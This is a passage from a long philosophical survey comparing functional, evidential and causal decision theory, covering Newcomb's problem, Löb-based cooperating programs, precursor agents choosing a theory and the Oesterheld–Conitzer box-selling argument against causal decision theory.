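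Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. Some of them, called modal agents, cooperate if and only if they can prove certain statements about each other. The simplest is FairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If two FairBots meet, a proof that both will cooperate would make them both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so they cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

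FairBot and PrudentBot are different programs, so their mutual cooperation is a precise example of choices that are coordinated although neither causes the other. But a modal agent chooses based on what it can prove about its opponent, not on what would follow if its own function returned something else. This method avoids the counterpossible without explaining it, and it helps only agents that can read each other's code.

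A more drastic option is to use a logic in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Such a logic would block both the proof that leads the agent to take the $5 and the proof that lets two FairBots cooperate. But the agent would still need a way to work out what would happen if it took the other bill.

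The agent could also rely on probabilities instead of proofs. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Before such an agent has worked out its own output, it can think that both answers are possible, and it can then calculate what to expect given each one. An agent who is already certain that she won't do something has no such luck. On the usual definition, a probability conditional on an event of probability zero requires dividing by zero. (Schwarz notes that many theorists reject this definition, so evidential decision theorists may have a way out.)

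A well-defined probability can still be a bad guide to action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then many other things would probably go wrong too. The agent therefore expects going right to end badly, so it goes left.

To learn what going right is like, the agent could sometimes pick a path at random, without being able to predict when. But the effects of a random act may differ from those of a deliberate one. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. She may overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, but she won't hire an agent that steals on purpose. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that it could steal and still be hired. Newcomb's problem has the same feature, since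 the predictor responds to how the agent normally decides.

### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

Even if an agent can safely imagine a different output, she still has to know what else in the world depends on it. MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then makes the answer negative, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours and only writes the answer differently.

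The calculator is physically the same in both stories, so MacAskill concludes that the algorithm a machine runs depends on how people interpret its inputs and outputs. If he is right, whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's own algorithm also depends on interpretation, and FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

A functional decision theorist can reply that it doesn't matter whether the algorithms count as the same. Whatever the minus sign means, someone who sees one display can work out the other, and both would have been different if the sum had been. Similarly, an agent's twin might run a translation of her program into another programming language. If she can prove that the translation never changes what the program does, she knows that the twin will cooperate if she does.

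This answers the example of the minus signs well, but MacAskill has a wider worry. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be matched with the algorithm's steps. There are many ways to match them, so a single process may run many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output from that function, even though the economy seems irrelevant to her choice.

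She might answer that nobody could construct such a match without already knowing what both the function and the economy do, so the match would never help her infer one from the other. That seems right, but she still needs a rule for which matches count.

Copies of an agent's algorithm can be hard to find even when they certainly exist. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. An agent that decides by searching for proofs doesn't have to recognise it, because some proof will contain the connection, but it may be misled by spurious proofs. An agent that uses a graph can avoid those, but someone has to draw the graph for it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the lack of any method for detecting these dependencies in raw data as the theory's biggest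 open problem.

### Predictors who do something simpler

A predictor has to be only slightly better than chance to give rise to Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't need to run the agent's decision procedure, or even a rough version of it. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where the agent is from. The predictor might instead know how she has behaved in the past. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will find the box hard to leave behind.

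A forecast based on nationality doesn't seem to depend on what the agent's function returns. Being Scottish may have affected how the agent makes decisions, but it isn't a result of how she makes them. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill replies that they would lose much of the motivation for their theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is true for an evidential decision theorist, but other people may be imagining a predictor who has studied them closely, and they might feel differently about one who knew only their nationality.

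Forecasts based on past behaviour are a harder case. If the predictor saw the agent face exactly the same problem last year, and nothing relevant about her has changed, then the function she is using now also produced last year's choice, and the forecast depends on that function. But if the predictor only saw her play poker, the function had a different input, and she has to decide whether to imagine that she played poker differently too. This is Schwarz's question about which other outputs to hold fixed, and FDT doesn't yet answer it.

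MacAskill also objects that FDT gives different recommendations in cases that barely differ. Suppose a physical condition tends to make people take one box and also, by some mechanical process, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this condition like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone checks for the condition and puts the money in the box if she finds it. MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to recommend taking one box here, because someone is making a prediction, and he finds the change arbitrary. But functional decision theorists can recommend taking both boxes in both cases, because the person filling the box is responding to the condition, which doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

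His second version is harder to answer. If the condition becomes more and more complicated until it amounts to a detailed model of how the agent thinks, FDT must at some point switch from two-boxing to one-boxing because of a tiny physical change. A sudden switch isn't always a problem. EDT also switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but near that point the two choices are worth almost the same. Functional decision theorists could say something similar if dependence came in degrees, but they would need a way to measure it.

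### Why not use conditional probability?

Conditional probability looks like an obvious measure of logical causation. The agent could compare the probability that the opaque box is full given that her function returns "one box" with the probability that it is full given "both boxes". If she is unsure what her function will return, both probabilities are defined, and she doesn't have to decide which machines run which algorithms.

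One critic argued in 2026 that this would turn FDT into a form of EDT. Suppose people with a certain gene tend to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. The agent's decision function doesn't affect her genes, but learning that it returns "one box" would make her more confident that she doesn't have the gene and that the opaque box is full. So she would take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend two. Similarly, in the smoking lesion problem, learning that her function returns "smoke" would make her more confident that she has the lesion, so she would give up smoking for no benefit.

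She could try treating her output as evidence only about the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she could smoke. The critic then changes the example so that the lesion is harmless, but a computer program checks people for it. When the program finds the lesion, it damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Now the damage depends on an algorithm's output, and the agent's output is evidence about that output. She would again abstain, even though smoking does her no harm.

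A functional decision theorist will answer that the agent should intervene on her function, not merely learn what it returns. The gene, the lesion and the program that checks for it come before her decision function in the graph, so setting the function's output changes none of them. That gives the right results, but it relies on a graph that already shows which correlations run through her function, and she can't work this out from her probabilities alone. If her brother thinks much as she does, she can estimate how likely he is to cooperate given that she does, but the critic doubts there is any further fact about how far his choice depends on her function.

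### Whether physical causes are any clearer

Defenders of FDT often reply that CDT has the same problems. Someone has to draw CDT's graphs too, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that a computer's act is the work of a huge number of transistors, not a single thing that can have its own node. A graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out the fact that some choices take more computation and might make the machine overheat. Ordinary counterfactuals are also vague, since people have to judge which alternative situation is closest to the real one. And if an intervention is a special kind of cause, then an explanation of causation in terms of interventions already relies on the idea of a cause.

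The comparison is only partly fair, because a graph for a logical decision theory is significantly harder to construct, as Soares and Fallenstein themselves say. Causal and logical decision theorists both have to find the agent's act in a detailed picture of the world, but logical decision theorists also have to separate algorithms from the machines that run them. Scientists can also test a claim about physical causes by changing one thing and seeing what happens. Nobody can test a claim about logical causes this way, because the output of a mathematical function can't be changed.

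Schwarz thinks there is a deeper difference. He denies that causal decision theorists have to imagine an agent who takes one box while her decision function still returns "both boxes". When he asks what would happen if she took one box, he imagines her function returning "one box" as well. He adds that the detailed versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't evaluate impossible propositions, and that even Pearl's approach probably doesn't.

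A functional decision theorist might object that if the agent is a fixed program, her function can't return "one box". But Schwarz can suppose that she was running a slightly different program or that a part failed, either of which could happen. CDT then holds fixed whatever her act doesn't influence, including the prediction. So both theories rely on vague suppositions, but CDT's don't have to be impossible.

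That doesn't make them the right ones to use. *Operationalizing FDT*, an online essay that tries to make the theory more precise, gives an example in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that does. All three copies will do the same thing, so if they press, the agent gains $997. But a causal decision theorist holds the other two copies' choices fixed. If neither of them presses, pressing would only cost her $1, and if both press, she gets the $1,000 whether or not she presses too. Her press would secure the $1,000 only if exactly one of the others pressed, which she knows won't happen, so she does nothing.

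According to the essay, FDT also considers impossible situations, but the ones causal decision theory considers in this example are much less reasonable. A causal decision theorist can reply that the situation she imagines is possible, because a copy could malfunction and press alone. She would find it harder to explain why three copies that are working properly should base their decision on such a rare malfunction.

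Schwarz also suggests that functional decision theorists could avoid impossible suppositions, much as Barnett does. An agent could imagine being the kind of agent who makes a different choice in this problem. But she still has to work out what else would be different if she were that kind of agent.

### An attempt to define the operation

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to say exactly what it means to set the output of a decision function. An agent who intervenes on her act in an ordinary causal graph doesn't have to worry about having already observed its effects, because they lie in the future. A logical graph is different. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's decision to rescue the agent depends on whether her algorithm pays, and once she is in the city, she knows that he rescued her. The agent therefore has to choose whether to forget what she has observed downstream of her output, as well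 as whether to cut the arrows leading into it. Without an earlier commitment, the four combinations have these results:

| | Keep observations downstream | Forget observations downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into her output | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays |
| Leave those arrows in place | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

So under FDT she has to forget that she is already safe. It is less clear whether she should also cut the arrows. The essay gives the example of an agent who finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both, although burning the money has no effect on when she dies. If she forgets, she keeps her money when the arrows are cut and burns it when they are left in place. The essay doesn't settle which version is better.

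It also suggests how to draw the graph. Statisticians can often work out part of a causal graph by checking which variables become independent once they know the values of others. An agent could do the same with mathematical facts she is unsure about. If she already knows the facts, she has no uncertainty to examine and would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, perhaps by using the probabilities that a logical inductor assigned before it had finished calculating. Alternatively, even if she knows both facts, she could count them as connected if their shortest proofs share parts, so that knowing one proof makes it easier to write the other.

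These ideas make the theory more specific, but they don't yet define logical causation. Shared parts of proofs show that two facts are connected, but not which depends on which. Different graphs can also have the same pattern of independence, although *Operationalizing FDT* expects further variables to rule out the wrong ones in practice. More importantly, its recommended procedure begins with an intuitive guess about the graph, which the agent then checks and revises. The essay says a proper version of the theory would remove this step. It also takes no position on the smoking lesion, one of the cases where people most need the theory to determine which correlations matter.

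### Copies, near copies and similar people

It is still clear that two exact copies with the same input will choose alike, barring a breakdown. An agent can prove this without knowing what the output is, and without a general theory of impossible suppositions. The same is true of a predictor who runs her exact program, and of a twin whose program she can prove is a faithful translation of hers.

Experimenters can't change what a function returns, but they can replace one program with another. If they replace the agent's program before copying it, both copies will behave differently, but if they replace it in only one room after the copying, the other copy won't change. Causal and functional decision theorists can agree about both results and still disagree about what the agent should conclude. Causal decision theorists think the second experiment shows what an agent who is already in her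 room can achieve. Functional decision theorists think it is no guide to her decision, because her copy is making the same decision.

The connection can be clear even when it is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs from the earlier twin case, cooperating is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000. FDT therefore recommends cooperating. The graph is easy to draw because the example specifies how the opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm and on chance.

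At the other extreme, eye colour and nationality don't depend on the output of anyone's decision function, however well they predict it. Most real cases fall somewhere between these and exact copies. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of herself and much less over agents who resemble her, but ask how this would work. An old friend might predict her choice partly by thinking the problem through as she would, and partly by remembering what people like her usually do. FDT doesn't yet provide a way to work out how much of that prediction depends on her.

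## What an agent loses by adopting a rival theory

Suppose someone is going to face Newcomb's predictor and hasn't yet settled which decision theory to follow. Call her a precursor agent. A one-boxer may warn her that causal decision theory will cost her a fortune. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so she appears to stand to lose $979,000. A causal decision theorist can answer that if the predictor has already done its work, adopting CDT costs her nothing:

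1. A loss counts against a choice only if the choice brings the loss about.
2. The predictor has already made its forecast, and has either filled the opaque box or left it empty.
3. So the precursor's choice of a theory doesn't bring about an empty box.
4. So even if she adopts CDT and then finds the box empty, adopting CDT did not cost her the million.

Step 1 applies to the choice of a theory the rule that causal decision theorists apply to every other choice.

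James Joyce gave the best-known statement of this attitude in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), where a two-boxer named Rachel explains to a one-boxer named Irene why she isn't rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, but only in the sense that she would have liked Irene's options. She still thinks Irene chose badly. Rachel was never going to get more than $1,000, and it is too late for her to change her type. Yudkowsky quotes the exchange in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* and objects that Rachel takes both boxes only because she believes she has no power over her type. A precursor is harder to describe as powerless, since she is choosing her type now. Whether this helps her depends on when the predictor examined her and how much it could foresee.

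### When the predictor looks

Suppose the precursor adopts a theory at 7 a.m. and chooses between the boxes at 9. The table shows her expected gain or loss from adopting CDT instead of a theory that recommends taking one box.

| When the predictor examines her | Causal reckoning | Logical reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | loses $979,000 | loses $979,000 |
| 6 a.m., and it can foresee which theory she will adopt | gains $1,000 | loses $979,000 |
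| 6 a.m., and it can't foresee which theory she will adopt | gains $1,000 | gains $1,000 |

The agent already has a theory when the predictor examines her at 8 a.m., and that theory is an ordinary cause of the forecast. The argument that she loses nothing by adopting CDT fails here, because at 7 a.m. the predictor has not yet filled the box or left it empty. Under CDT, the precursor should therefore become a one-boxer, and she should be willing to pay almost $979,000 for the change.

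Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem*, bases his whole solution on this point. He divides the problem into the stages before and after the predictor gains its information. In the earlier stage, an agent should commit herself to one-boxing, since this makes it more likely that the million will be there. In the later stage, he thinks the evidence unequivocally favours taking both boxes.

A precursor who is convinced that taking both boxes will be rational when the time comes may be unable to make herself intend anything else. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make the person ill for a day, and the money arrives in the morning whether or not she later drinks it. She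 has an excellent reason to intend to drink, but by the afternoon she has no reason to drink. Burgess takes both puzzles to show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. A precursor who knows that she can't form the intention may need something stronger, such as a real change in how she makes decisions.

Now suppose that the predictor examined her at 6 a.m. and predicted that she would spend the next hour reading about decision theory and then adopt CDT. On a causal calculation, adopting CDT will earn her $1,000 more than adopting a one-boxing theory, whether or not the box contains the million. A logical decision theorist disagrees, because the predictor also forecast her reading and thinking. If they had led her to adopt a one-boxing theory, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and filled the box. On this calculation, adopting CDT has an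 expected value of $11,000, and adopting the one-boxing theory has an expected value of $990,000. An evidential decision theorist gets the same two figures.

Choosing a theory raises the same dispute as choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem, so asking which theory to choose, instead of which act, does not resolve it.

### A predictor who knows the theories but not the person

A predictor might know exactly what each theory recommends and still be unable to tell which one a particular person will adopt. Working out what a theory recommends takes only a short calculation, and anyone who does it correctly gets the same answer. But someone who is undecided between theories may be swayed by her temperament or by the wording of an argument she heard that morning, so the predictor would need a far more detailed model of her to forecast her choice.

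Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin to guess whether she will adopt FDT or CDT. It then fills the box if the theory it guessed would take one box in this situation. FDT would and CDT wouldn't, as the predictor knows, so the box has a 50% chance of being full whichever theory she adopts:

Adopt FDT and take one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Adopt CDT and take both: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

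The agent does better by adopting CDT, and a logical decision theorist can agree. Nothing the predictor did depends on which theory she adopts, so she no longer has a logical reason to adopt a one-boxing theory and leave $1,000 behind. This is true even though the predictor still knows what one-boxing theories recommend.

An agent who already follows FDT should still take one box here. If her decision function returned "both boxes", the predictor would have known that FDT recommends two-boxing and left the box empty however the coin landed, so she would get $1,000. Because the function returns "one box", her expected payoff is $500,000. The prediction depends on what FDT recommends but not on who follows it, so a precursor can profit from FDT's recommendation without adopting FDT.

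In this example, the algorithm controls the prediction, and the person choosing among algorithms does not. This matters for how logical decision theorists describe their view, since they would naturally say that the agent controls the prediction. The difference is slight for someone who settled on FDT years ago, but it is worth $1,000 to a precursor, who has to decide whether she is asking what the algorithm should return or asking whether she should run it.

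Few precursors could count on being so hard to predict, though. If the predictor foresees a precursor's choice of theory with accuracy q, adopting the one-boxing theory has the higher evidential expected value whenever q exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in the original problem. For a functional decision theorist, adopting it is better only if the forecast also depends on the precursor's deliberation. If the predictor relied only on the fact that she is Scottish and that Scots tend to adopt one-boxing theories, functional decision theory permits her to adopt CDT.

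### What a causal decision theorist would turn herself into

A computer program might go beyond forming intentions and rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has always followed CDT and gains this ability at 7 a.m. It expects to meet predictors later in the day and asks which way of deciding would cause the best results.

Suppose an agent can rewrite its code at 7, and a predictor will present the boxes at 9. If the predictor scans the agent at 8, the new code will be one of the causes of the forecast, so the agent wants its future self to take one box. If the predictor already scanned it at 6, rewriting the code can't alter the forecast, so the agent wants its future self to take both. The predictor knows equally well in both cases what the agent will do at 9. A predictor who scanned the agent at 6 has already foreseen the rewrite and what the new code would do.

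Logical decision theorists call the resulting decision rule Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky describes it as logical decision theory for correlations that form after the change and CDT for correlations that formed before it. With the 99% predictor, an agent using Son-of-CDT averages $990,000 from the later scan and $11,000 from the earlier one. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made earlier, even though a clone made at 6 would have rewritten itself at 7 into the same program.

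Whether Son-of-CDT takes one box or both depends on whether the change influenced the forecast, not on which came first, because CDT evaluates the change by its effects. Suppose someone copied the agent's code at one minute to seven, just before the change, and doesn't examine the copy until noon. The forecast comes hours after the change but isn't influenced by it, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes. It would take one if the same person had reached the same forecast by watching the new program run.

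At 7 a.m., the agent expects to gain nothing by going further and installing a logical decision theory without the cut-off. It doesn't expect such a program to earn more from earlier scans, because it holds fixed any forecast that someone has already made, and given that forecast, a program that takes one box would only earn $1,000 less. If the predictor were going to examine the new program afresh, the agent would want it to take one box, but Son-of-CDT would do that too.

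Yudkowsky thinks this makes CDT an unattractive account of rationality. He describes a causal decision theorist who, before the predictor arrives, pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her if she takes the extra $1,000. If she later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, she will pay another $100 to do so. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency and usually regard it as a sign that something has gone wrong. A causal decision theorist can reply that her circumstances changed, because she could still affect what went into the box when she hired the assistant but no longer could when she dismissed him.

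### Agents who can bind themselves

The gunman and the rewritten code both let an agent bind herself, which means making it certain now that she will act in a particular way later. Some philosophers think that many of the losses people blame on decision theories come from being unable to do this. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested this in 2004, using a story without a predictor.

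In the story of Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whether she accepts any single piece makes no difference to whether she accepts infinitely many of the others, so she does better by taking each one. She therefore takes them all and is expelled, ending up with a total of −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first hundred pieces and stop, then according to CDT, she should.

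Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, draws a general principle from this defence: if a theory gives a strange result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He then shows that the principle hurts CDT in the argument about who gets rich. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will do so before she sees what they contain, and she will become rich. She can also bind herself to bet on the Yankees before the predictor tells her whether she will win. By Meacham's principle, then, the losses she suffers when she can't bind herself don't count against her theory. But if Newcomb's predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a causal decision theorist who can bind herself at any time still can't influence what is in the box by doing so. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

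The forecast about this agent had already been made when she was born, so she has always been in the position that the table describes as a forecast that came first. The causalist usually advises agents to prepare while there is still time, but this advice is no use to her because she never had time to prepare before the forecast.

Meacham still rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has options that other agents lack, and so faces a different problem. The fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't. Meacham grants that it would be unfair to blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding, but he describes a rule that does avoid it. Under his *cohesive decision theory*, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial credences and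 utilities, whether or not she ever had the chance to bind herself.

Under cohesive decision theory, the precursor would not need to rewrite herself in advance. But the theory needs a definition of initial credences. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences an agent ever had, and prefers the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence. The theory also has evidential and causal versions. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent's birth, a causalist would not have bound herself to take one box, so under the causal version she should still take both. The agent therefore still needs to know what counts as a consequence of her strategy, even when she evaluates it from an earlier standpoint.

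### The standard she already has to use

In a 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that the question of which decision method to use for a series of problems "is itself a decision problem". A precursor therefore can't work out what she would lose by adopting a theory until she has a way to work out what she would lose by making a choice.

The argument that adopting CDT costs her nothing assumes that a loss counts against a choice only if the choice causes it, a principle that causalists accept and their opponents reject. The argument gives her no reason to accept this principle. If she already accepts it, she is already a causalist about the choice of theories, and the argument shows only that adopting CDT is acceptable by CDT's own standards once the forecast has been made. The one-boxer's warning that adopting CDT costs her $979,000 has the same fault,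 because it assumes that she should count the contents of the box among the results of adopting CDT.

An agent might know the full timeline, including when the predictor examined her, as well as how accurate the predictor is and that nearly everyone who adopts causal decision theory (CDT) finds the box empty. She still couldn't determine from these facts whether she should count the missing million as a loss due to her choice.

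*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to build a stronger argument by dividing the game into the periods before and after the agent forms a view about what she will do. In the earlier period, she is very confident that she will get the million if she takes one box and that she won't if she takes both. So she rationally believes that she will almost certainly get more if she takes one box. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, since the belief is only about what the agent would learn from her choice.

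Burgess objects to relying on the belief for another reason. The million-dollar expectation, he says, rests on evidence that the agent will have only if she takes one box, and that evidence is hypothetical while she is deliberating. If she uses only the evidence she actually has, two-boxing is the better choice at every moment of her deliberation. But a one-boxer will reply that the expectation rests on the predictor's record, which is evidence the agent already has. An uncommitted agent can find both descriptions accurate, so being uncommitted doesn't give her a neutral way to choose between them.

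The case for adopting a rival theory would be stronger if CDT led an agent into losses by CDT's own standard. Satan's Apple may be an example, but it requires the agent to make infinitely many choices in two minutes.

### Buying an empty box

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

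Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains anything:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential decision theorist therefore keeps his money, and so does a functional decision theorist. A causal decision theorist buys a box. Write p0, p1 and p2 for his credences that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 is full if she predicted that he would buy nothing or box 2, so its chance of being full is p0 + p2. For box 2 the chance is p0 + p1. The two chances add up to 1 + p0, because p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1. At least one box must then have a 50% chance or better of being full, and CDT values it at:

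0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more

So he buys that box. As soon as he has paid, he notices which box he chose, concludes that it is probably empty, and values it at 75 cents.

The earlier problems with frustrating predictors had the same structure, but the causalist still gained something in them. Here he could have avoided any loss by refusing. That makes it harder for him to use the two-boxer's standard excuse for being poor, which is that she made the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that no one profits from a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, whereas this seller makes 25 cents on each sale and so has good reason to look for more customers like him.

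The buyer can still defend his choice. If he were the sort of person who refuses, the seller would probably have foreseen it and filled both boxes, and by refusing the buyer would give up a sure profit of $2. Under CDT, people who refuse are passing up a bargain. The figure of −$0.25 is also wrong under CDT, because it uses the probability that a box is full given that he buys it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an argument about expected losses is weaker when the two sides disagree about what to expect, so they add a step that makes the loss certain.

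### Paying not to be asked

In the extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

If he refuses to pay on Monday and refuses to buy on Tuesday, he loses nothing. But he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday he can only forecast that purchase, and he does so as any onlooker would. He expects the box to be empty, probably, and expects to lose $0.25 on average. Paying $0.20 is better than that, so he pays, and he is certain to end up $0.20 poorer than if he had refused both times.

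Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra offer before the sale because the more obvious scheme, letting the buyer return the box for a small fee, wouldn't work. He would foresee returning the box and so wouldn't buy it. They also show that the seller needs no inside knowledge, since someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without her ever looking inside.

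He would pay on Monday even if he followed EDT that day, provided he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so he loses the 20 cents because he expects to follow CDT later. This comes closer than anything on the precursor's timeline to a loss from having adopted the theory, because even CDT recommends paying on Monday to avoid the choice he would make under CDT on Tuesday.

It wouldn't help the buyer to rewrite himself on Monday either. He can no longer influence Sunday's prediction, so he would program himself to buy whichever box then seemed more likely to be full. Son-of-CDT one-boxes only when the prediction is made after the rewrite. For the same reason, it refuses the seller's boxes only if the buyer rewrites himself before Sunday.

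### How a causal decision theorist could reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies the causalist might make. One is that nobody could predict him well enough. But the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance. Suppose she puts money in just one box, and 51% of the time she correctly predicts which box he will buy and leaves it empty. If she puts in $2.02 instead of $3, he still thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.01, and she still makes about a cent per sale. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

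The buyer might toss a coin to decide which box to buy. CDT never requires this, because by its standard tossing the coin is at best as good as buying the better box. If the seller can see him reach for a coin, she can empty both boxes when he does. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so CDT would rule it out, and he would again have to choose a box without it.

A causalist might instead say that his theory isn't meant for such strange situations and shouldn't be judged by how it handles them. This reply is awkward because causal decision theorists themselves use Newcomb's problem, which is very similar to the seller's offer, to explain what is distinctive about their theory.

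The buyer could also defend his Monday payment by pointing out that agents who follow CDT often want different things at different times. So do agents who follow EDT, who would bind themselves to one-box before seeing into transparent boxes and regret it afterwards. In those cases, the agent's preferences change because the predictor examines the agent or the agent sees what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new about it. He values the purchase differently on the two days only because on Monday it is a future decision and on Tuesday it is the one he is making. They think this is much harder to defend, though they add that philosophers don't yet agree on how much we can conclude from sequences of decisions.

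Other replies change the theory. Some causalists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, which means that it must still look best to an agent who is certain she will make it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing passes this test, but here no option does. If the buyer is sure that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure that he will buy neither, each looks worth more than its price.

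A causalist could also choose a whole plan on Monday and stick to it on Tuesday. He would then never pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is certain to leave him better off. But he would still buy a box when the seller makes only Tuesday's offer, and lose 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a further difficulty about when a plan begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she has to follow the plan that would have been best at her first decision, she should take one box, because she made that decision before the scan. If nobody had offered her a peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan and she should take both. Few causalists will accept that the number of boxes she should take depends on whether someone offered her a peppermint. It is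 also unclear what the plan theory implies if the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and his bank account, decides on Monday whether to pay.

The most promising change is to let the buyer consider a range of probabilities that box 1 is full, since he may have no good basis for a single one. Suppose box 1 is probably empty on some of these probabilities and box 2 is on others, and he judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. Buying either box then looks like a losing deal, so he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is $1,000 better whatever the probabilities are. But he has to give up the principle, which some philosophers accept, that a rational agent should always take at least one of two bets when one pays off wherever the other fails.

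Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and they think some causalists may prefer to become one-boxers. But the cautious buyer keeps his money without becoming a one-boxer. A precursor impressed by the seller's scheme has a reason to avoid standard CDT, which relies on a single set of probabilities, but she would need another argument for leaving the $1,000 behind.

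## Which standard should compare decision theories

If losing money shows that a theory is bad, a buyer who loses 20 cents to a seller he could have ignored has a reason to doubt standard CDT. One-boxers assume something similar when they point to their million. Two-boxers count the money differently and conclude that they come out ahead. The two sides could settle the dispute by comparing money only if they had a standard that both could accept before knowing which theory it favoured.

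### Average winnings

One-boxers traditionally put their case as a question: if two-boxers are so rational, why aren't they rich? Behind the question is an argument:

1. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.
2. Anyone who knows the rules can foresee this.
3. If the followers of one theory foreseeably end up richer than the followers of another, and all of them want only money, the first theory is the better guide to choice.
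4. So a theory that recommends one-boxing is a better guide than CDT.

Causal decision theorists reject step 3. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early version of CDT in 1978, concluded instead that if someone is good at predicting people and richly rewards those she expects to be irrational, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis likewise held that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

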